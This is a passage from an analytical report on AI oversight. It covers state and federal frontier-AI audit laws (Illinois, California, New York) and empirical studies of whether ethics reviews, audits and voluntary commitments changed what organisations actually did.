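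The company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm that has hired such people for earlier work could qualify. The developer chooses its own auditor, and nobody approves auditors in advance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't require the developer to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't stop an auditor's staff from going to work for the developer soon after the audit.

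The company must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This is much more access than most voluntary evaluators get. But the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict taking notes on them, copying them or keeping them. These precautions against theft are understandable, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work, because the evidence may never leave the company's premises.

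The law also doesn't mention interviews with staff. It protects safety employees who report violations or dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list auditors. An employee who volunteers something to the auditor would have to rely on some other law for protection. That looks like an important omission, because staff often know things that aren't in the documents.

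In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

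The act limits this audit to compliance with one section, though law firms have summarised it as an audit of compliance with the whole act. That section covers the framework, the reports a company publishes with each new model, its summaries of the risks of using models internally, and the truth of its statements about risk. The duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check directly whether the company has met them.

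Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, which it writes itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as secrecy allows. The agency and the attorney general can also ask for access to the report, but under the law that version is also "with redactions". It seems odd that the officials who enforce the law might have to rely on a company's account of what its auditor wrote.

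A bad audit report carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the attorney general a case, because a company that breaks its own framework is violating the law. Failing to have an audit is also a violation. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue and about what an AAL-2 audit might cost. The fine alone would not make a company comply, but a missing report would be embarrassing and easy to notice, because everyone will know which few companies should have published one.

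### Auditing a company against its own promises

The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves nearly all of the content to the company. Much of the audit will therefore test whether the company has done what it said it would.

One hypothetical developer promises not to release a model unless it refuses at least 99 of 100 attempts by outside testers to get help with a biological weapon. Another promises to "assess biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards". The first releases a model that refuses 97 attempts. The second runs a few tests of its own and releases a model that would have refused only 70. The auditor must report the first company's deviation, and the company may then be fined. The auditor might object that the second company's framework is too vague to meet the law, but an auditor that accepts the framework has almost nothing to measure the model against.

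This gives companies a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. A company can also lower a standard it expects to miss. The first developer could lower its standard from 99 to 95 before the release, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and pass the audit. The change would at least be public, so a journalist could ask about it.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, since certified companies also set their own objectives. But an audit of a company's promises can still show whether staff ran the tests the framework calls for, whether the person who was supposed to approve the release did so, and whether the company told the public the truth about either. Outsiders currently have no reliable way to check any of this. The Gujarat experiment showed that people who write reports about safety limits don't always take the measurements.

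The audit can't establish that a company's thresholds are low enough, that its safeguards are strong enough, or that its model is safe. The law also doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation", so auditors have to use their judgement. If a company skipped a promised test for one release out of ten, one auditor might call that a material deviation and another might not.

The law also does not say which assurance level an audit should reach. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent six months repeating the company's tests could both write that the company had substantially complied. The methods section is therefore the first thing to read in an Illinois report. A report under this law cannot reach AAL-3 if the company pays for it, because Brundage and colleagues require outside funding at that level.

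### California's missing clause and its new auditors

California passed the first of these state laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, and the bill once contained an audit clause, but legislators removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law has no audit requirement. Instead, a large developer must cover its use of third-party evaluators in its framework and state in its report on each new model how far they were involved. Illinois adopted much of California's wording and added an audit requirement.

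On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, so StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is misleading when it describes them as "new audit requirements".

California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to assess AI systems. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis written before the final vote, these organizations would check whether a system complies with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". Developers do not have to seek either assessment, and SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a California State Senate press release.

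AB 1405 regulates auditors by creating a state registry, due by 2029, and setting standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry should help buyers avoid the least suitable firms, but it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

California is therefore developing a supply of approved auditors before many developers need them, while Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could choose an organisation that California has designated, which would be decent evidence of "demonstrated competence". California could also make verification compulsory later, when it would know more about how good the auditors are.

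### Whether New York requires an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require an audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among a large developer's duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included this duty and that an amendment removed it in March 2026.

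Both law firms appear to have relied on an early draft. The bill required independent audits when legislators introduced it in March 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records. In May, a coalition of associations objected to the annual audits in subdivision 4 of section 1421, in a letter posted by the R Street Institute (2025). Legislators removed the audit clause before the bill reached Hochul. In the text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), subdivision 4 covers reporting safety incidents, and no other clause requires audits.

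The signed text had one provision that would have helped outside reviewers, which required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole act, and the new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits this requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to report how far they were involved in assessing each new model, so a company that used none would presumably have to disclose that.

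The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". This power probably does not allow the office to order audits.

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor, introduced a bill to add them. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would correct several weaknesses in the Illinois law:

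- The auditor, which the bill calls a verifier, would report where a framework is too vague to check, and whether the company's redactions were justified.
- The verifier would write and publish the summary, not the company.
- The state could read the full report without redactions.
- From 2029, companies could use only verifiers that the state had accredited, and the state could revoke the accreditation.
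- The state could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave.

The bill has not got far. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists its referral to a committee on 15 May as the last action.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could go further than the states have. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

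Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms to third parties.

If government evaluators were stationed inside AI companies, the companies would no longer choose or pay their auditors. The evaluators might also hear things in conversation that nobody would put in a document for a visiting firm. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power to oversee AI. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. They acknowledge that British and American government bodies already do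 valuable tests of models before release, but this is a much smaller task than overseeing several companies full-time.

A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict in substance.

### Are compulsory audits premature?

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for judging whether a frontier model is safe, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for evaluating these models as nascent. This criticism is fair, but it has less force against the audit that Illinois requires, because auditors have long had accepted ways to sample records, question staff and test internal controls. These methods are enough to find out whether a company kept its promises. They don't show whether the promises were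 adequate, but the law doesn't clearly ask for that, and the criticism would be much harder to answer if it did.

There are also few people who understand both auditing and frontier models. But probably no more than a dozen or two companies need an audit, and the law gives auditors until 2028 to prepare. They can also contract specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A shortage is still likely in the first year, and it may lead to thin reports rather than missing ones.

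The small number of clients could also tempt auditors to be lenient. If a specialist audit firm had four clients, each paying $1.5 million a year, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income, so the temptation would be strong. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. A big accountancy firm would depend less on any one audit fee, but it might hope to sell the same company a lot of other work.

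Companies also object to having to satisfy several states at once. The coalition that wrote to New York's legislators feared "friction and delay" and barriers to new firms. For now, fragmentation is more of a concern in principle than in practice, because the three laws share most of their definitions and New York rewrote its act largely to match California's. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two states give them 72 hours, but only Illinois requires an audit, so no company faces two. If New York also required one, a single auditor could probably do most of the work for both. The $500 million threshold exempts nearly all new firms, and Illinois lets companies release a model without waiting for the auditor.

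Some of the companies have supported regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it that December. Neither law imposes an audit, so support for them is weak evidence of whether a company would support one.

In its later guidance on the Illinois law, the law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is sensible advice for a client, but if staff move every awkward discussion into letters to lawyers, the auditor may learn little about what worried them.

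The hardest objection to answer is that developers will capture their auditors. Illinois lets a developer choose, pay and replace its auditor, and decide how much evidence the auditor may keep. The bans on financial interests and result-based fees address the most blatant abuses, and publishing the report will help if independent experts read it closely. But no public body will inspect the auditors' work, whereas one does in American financial auditing. The attorney general can sue a developer that has no audit, and might argue in court that a sham audit doesn't count, but the act gives the state no power to stop the auditor who wrote it from doing more audits.

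## Finding out whether a review changed practice

Illinois's first audit reports won't appear until 2028, but other AI reviews have been running for years, and a few researchers have tried to find out what difference they made. A company can usually point to changes that followed a review. Some would have happened anyway, and others affect only the wording of a document or disappear once the reviewers leave.

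### Keeping a useful record

An organisation that wants to know what a review achieved should record its plans before the review starts. The record should cover what the organisation plans to build, how it will test the system, when it will release it and what it already intends to change. Someone who can't edit the record should hold a dated copy. Suppose the invented CV-screening vendor decides in January to stop marking people down for gaps in their employment. Its ethics panel recommends the same change in March, and the vendor makes it in May. Without the January record, nearly everyone would credit the panel, including honest people who had forgotten the order of events.

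After the review, each recommendation needs its own log entry with the organisation's answer, the person responsible, evidence of what was done and the kind of change made. If the panel warns that the hiring software puts too few women near the top of its ranking, the vendor could add a caution to its brochure, which changes only the wording; make a manager sign off a test of the top tenth of the ranking before each release, which changes a procedure; or retrain the model, which changes the product. Only the employers' shortlists would show whether the outcome for women had changed, and it might not if recruiters ignore the ranking. A change of wording is sometimes enough, for example when the vendor was already running the right test but had failed to mention it.

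Somebody should check the log again after release and a year later, because teams can stop keeping their promises. The manager who agreed to the new test may leave, or a rushed team may build the next version from old code. The person checking should preferably have had no part in the review.

Even a careful log will miss changes that people make because they know a review is coming. If a team quietly drops a dubious feature the week before the panel meets, the panel makes no recommendation about it that could be traced, so a log can understate a panel's influence as well as exaggerate it.

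### What would have happened without the review

The log shows what happened after the advice, but not whether the advice caused it. Testing that requires comparing projects that received the advice with similar projects that didn't. The safest way to make the two groups similar is random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A large company could run a randomized trial of its ethics panel's advice fairly cheaply. The panel would review 40 projects and write advice on all of them, but send it to only 20 teams, chosen at random, and withhold the rest for six months. It would still have to warn any team at once about anything dangerous. If 9 of the 20 teams with advice fixed the main problem the panel found, and 5 of the other 20 fixed theirs without it, the advice would account for about four of the nine fixes. Someone relying on a log of advice and fixes would have credited it with all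 nine.

Even that difference could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 85 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size (45% against 25%). Few companies have that many projects to review, but research funders and large conferences do.

Without a lottery, an organisation can introduce the review in some departments a year before others, or compare trends in reviewed and unreviewed projects, as in the earlier example about certified vendors. Selection is the main danger here too, because teams that volunteer for an ethics review probably already care more about ethics.

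### Asking the people under review

Most evidence about ethics reviews comes from asking participants, and the best-known example is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. American universities have ethics boards for research on people, but under federal rules these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the research. Much AI research therefore falls outside their review. Stanford's review covers risks to society, and researchers must complete it before they can receive a grant from a participating programme.

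Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the panel's first year, when it considered 41 proposals that an AI institute at the university wanted to fund. Applicants had to write a short statement of what their project might do to society and how they would reduce the risks. At least two academics from different fields read each one. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported every proposal.

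In one large project to build an AI tutor, the panel worried that software rewarded for keeping students enrolled might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, so the researchers promised to design it for use with a teacher in the room. In another project, on sensing stress at work, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published. This promise was mostly about what the papers would say, though other engineers might copy the design.

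Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind the 35 small grants, and 58% of those who answered said that the review had influenced their project's design. Researchers from 23 of the projects answered. The percentages fit 15 yes answers from 26 people, so some projects probably had more than one respondent. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects without a respondent, it influenced at most 15 of the 35, or 43%. The programme's own page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. That range accounts for the small sample but not for the possibility that people who liked the review were more likely to reply.

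"Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change to their research, and one of those was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have mattered if they had come before data collection.

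Self-reports like these can overstate or understate the review's effect. People who have just received a grant may be generous about the process that came with it, few researchers like to say that ethical advice had no effect on them, and some may forget what they had planned before the review. But people also sometimes absorb a suggestion and later remember it as their own. Stanford used interviewers from outside the review's faculty and the funding programme, which should have made criticism easier, but the people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation.

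Researchers had to take part in the review to get funding, so it reached people who would never have volunteered. Some self-selection remained, because a few people said they had applied to the programme partly because of the review. There was also no comparison group, since every funded project was reviewed. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review and say that other factors could explain the answers.

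The review has since grown. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the projects, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in grants. The letter describes common risks and improvements to the process but gives no new measure of the review's effect. The larger number of proposals makes a better study possible. Panel members score their concern about each proposal from 1 to 5, and those scores help determine which researchers must respond. Proposals just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so a researcher could compare how far their designs later changed. This would measure the effect of the extra discussion, though not of the review as a whole.

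Watching people is better than relying on their memories. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent a voluntary, independent audit of whether its use of AI matched its published ethics principles. The main difficulties were common to large companies, and included agreeing on the audit's scope, applying one standard across business areas that run themselves, and measuring actual outcomes.

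The audit's effect would have been hard to isolate in any case, because AstraZeneca also wrote a compliance document and a guide for developers, and set up a board for high-risk uses and an advice service for staff. Any of these could have improved its AI projects. A companion study, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), follows the company for two years and reports that the external review gave it valuable feedback. Three of the study's authors worked in AstraZeneca's data office and had helped to run the programme. Feedback is an early step, and a reader would also want to know what the company did with it.

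### Comparing a paper before and after

Documents are more reliable than people's memories. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether ethical criticism has a lasting effect. It studies the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. ICLR publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects, so outsiders can see what a reviewer objected to and later look for the same work elsewhere.

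Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged papers among nearly 48,000 submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers and checked the likely matches by hand, which left 446 resubmissions. For each one, they compared the part of the research that had caused concern across versions.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
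| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. In most of those papers the authors had changed both their methods and their procedures.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version if the paper was rejected. The new reviewers might never learn that anyone had objected. For most of the papers, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could easily treat it as one person's opinion. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a coin flip.

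The 17% is only a rough estimate of what flags achieve. It is too high if some authors would have changed their methods anyway, because a technical reviewer asked for the same test or because the project had moved on. Nishi and colleagues had no group of similar papers without flags, so they can't say how often that happened. They also didn't judge whether each flag was justified, so the ignored flags may include mistaken ones, which shouldn't count as failures.

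It may also be too low. The study traced fewer than a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and it would miss any harmful project that authors abandoned because of a flag, the largest change a reviewer could hope for. Of the 1,411 papers without a confirmed resubmission, some were probably still unpublished and others had changed too much to recognise. If authors had dropped only a tenth of them over ethics, that would be about 140 projects, nearly twice the 76 that visibly changed. The study also leaves out about 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made real changes to get in.

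How researchers respond to reviews of conference papers is only a limited guide to how companies respond to reviews of their products. A researcher who has finished the experiments has little reason to repeat them for one reviewer. A company can often change its software after release, and customers, lawyers and regulators may be asking it to. But the product may already be affecting people when the criticism arrives, and delay may cost the company a lot of money.

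### Following police software through a committee

Since 2019, a committee of outside experts, police representatives and lay members has advised West Midlands Police, an English force, and its elected commissioner on software that the force's data scientists build for practical use. The committee can recommend approving, changing or rejecting a project, but it has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable makes the final decision.

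For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, read the committee's minutes and looked at two of the tools. Marion Oswald, who led the project, also chairs the committee. Northumbria University, where she works, says that other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis. That reduces the conflict of interest, though they were still assessing their project leader's committee.

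The clearest effect was on a model that predicts which offenders will go on to commit more serious crimes. The committee worried about the use of stop-and-search records, and the data scientists removed records of searches that had found nothing. The force's briefing papers confirm this, and a police interviewee said that the model worked no worse afterwards. The model changed, but the effect on the public is much less certain, because the force's internal evaluation suggested that the officers who manage offenders didn't use it much.

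The same model shows why interviews need checking. One committee member recalled advising the force to use data only on people who had been charged, not on those who were only suspects. But the documents suggest that the original model had already excluded suspects who had not been charged, and one police interviewee remembered the force choosing this because it seemed more ethical. The committee may therefore deserve less credit than its member thought. A dated plan would have shown whether the force made this choice before it received the advice.

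The exclusion was also questioned in 2022, when an internal evaluation recommended adding data on suspects, partly because officers already used it in their work. The committee was still discussing the proposal in June 2024, and some members were concerned about the presumption of innocence. A study that ended in 2021 would have recorded the exclusion as a lasting safeguard.

The force also took part in a national project to predict who would commit a crime with a gun or knife. The committee repeatedly objected that an accuracy of 54% was too low, and a police interviewee said that the project was shelved partly as a result. The true accuracy then turned out to be even lower, because an error in the code had inflated the figure. As with OpenAI's shelved adult mode, the advice and a technical failure were both reasons to stop.

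Oswald and colleagues found that the data scientists had begun to anticipate the committee's concerns when they planned new projects, an influence that no list of recommendations would capture. They also found that no public document systematically records whether the force followed each piece of advice. One committee member hoped it was making a difference but added, "I, as a committee member, can't actually see that". The committee also rarely heard what happened after the force began using a tool. By 2022 the offender model was right about only 38% of the people it flagged as future high-harm offenders, and the minutes don't record any comment from the committee on the decline.

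The committee now has a broader remit and a new name, and its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes its advice on a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they weren't talking to a real person, and a redesign let them bypass the bot to reach a human. Anyone who rings the number can check whether these features exist, but the panel's own account is the only evidence a reader has that the panel brought them about.

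### Measuring companies from outside

Outsiders can sometimes test a company's products without its permission. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that guessed people's sex from photographs of their faces. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the company behind Face++), none of which had asked for the test.

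Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5% respectively, higher than the new rates of any of the three named companies.

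This is unusually good evidence because it measures what the products did, and the improvement was largest for the group that the audit had highlighted. But the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so their error rates might have been falling too. The named companies also knew what kind of faces the researchers would use, and could have improved more on those than on others. Still, public embarrassment most likely made them fix a problem they could have found themselves. The result is several years old and concerns an error that was easy to measure. A repeat test would be much harder to design for a vague promise to respect users.

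In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, then settled the rest with their colleagues.

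The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, and the average there was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Some of these low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

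High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no such models and passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A company that had tested its models for years before it signed gets the same point as one that started because of its promise, so the 53% measures published conduct and not the effect of signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74% and the other ten 41%. This could mean that the group helps its members keep their promises, or that the companies with the most safety staff joined it.

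Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making each commitment, companies report what they did to meet it. A report on the day of signing would be just as useful, because it would give later researchers a baseline for comparison.

### Which designs can support a causal claim

| Review | How researchers studied it | What they compared it with | Strongest change found | Can it support a causal claim? |
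|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's funding review | Survey and interviews soon afterwards | Nothing | Four of 16 interviewees named a change to their research | Only through participants' own accounts |
| Conference ethics flags | Two versions of 446 papers | The earlier version, but no papers without flags | Methods or procedures changed in 17% | Not for the overall effect |
| West Midlands committee | Interviews, minutes and a look at two tools | Earlier documents, for some decisions | Records removed from a predictive model | For a few decisions, but not for the committee as a whole |
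| AstraZeneca's audit | 12 months of observation and interviews | Nothing | Feedback that the company found useful | No |
| Public test of face analysis | The same test, repeated | The earlier results, and two companies tested only once | Large falls in error rates | Fairly well, though other causes remain possible |
| White House commitments | One scoring of public documents | Other signatories | None, because there was no earlier score | No |

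None of these studies used random assignment. The Gujarat experiment did, and it remains the best causal evidence in this field even though it concerns factories. But it compared two ways of running a compulsory audit, so it can't show how either compares with no audit.

### Whether "voluntary" is the right thing to ask about

A reasonable hypothesis is that a review's effect depends less on whether it is voluntary than on whether it happens early, whether the project must pass it to continue, and whether outsiders see the result. A review that a project must pass is often called a gate, and Stanford's requirement that projects complete a review before receiving grant money is an example.

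The label predicts little, as hypothesized. Among voluntary schemes, ISO 14001 did fairly well and Responsible Care did badly. Compulsory schemes vary just as much. Auditors in Gujarat reported unreliably before the reform and far more honestly after it, while New York City's audits are still hard to find even though employers must publish them.

It is harder to show which of the three features matters. Stanford's review comes early and the conference flags come late, but their results can't be compared directly because the 58% for Stanford counts respondents who reported an influence, while the 17% for the conference counts papers that changed. The closest Stanford equivalent to the 17% is the four of 16 interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change, and that sample is too small to distinguish the two rates reliably. The better evidence on timing comes from only one person, the researcher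 who had already collected the data. However, the face analysis companies made large improvements to products that were already on sale.

The case for gates is somewhat better. Researchers who submitted papers to ICLR made concessions while reviewers could still affect the decision, and often dropped them once they couldn't. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same researchers were facing the same criticism. But the finding comes from 25 papers that the study's researchers picked by hand. A gate can also be informal. In the West Midlands, one police interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they didn't legally need. New York's law creates a formal gate, but it has hardly been enforced.

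Publication has the best single result, from the face analysis test, which published a number next to each company's name. It probably works less well when the finding is hard to summarise or the company has no reputation to protect. The White House study can't resolve this because it credited companies only for what they had published.

Compulsion still matters more than the hypothesis implies, because a company can drop an approval requirement that it set for itself, and it is most tempted to do so when the reviewers object to something profitable. Axon's board voted against a Taser drone, and the company announced one anyway. Stanford's researchers couldn't go ahead without their reviewers' approval, because the money belonged to someone else.

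A conference could test much of this without waiting for a law. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the old concern. They also want some ethics review to happen before the experiments are finished. A conference could require disclosure for a random half of its resubmissions and check a year later whether those authors had changed their methods more often than the rest. ICLR flagged more than 1,000 papers in 2026 alone, so there would be enough cases to detect a difference.
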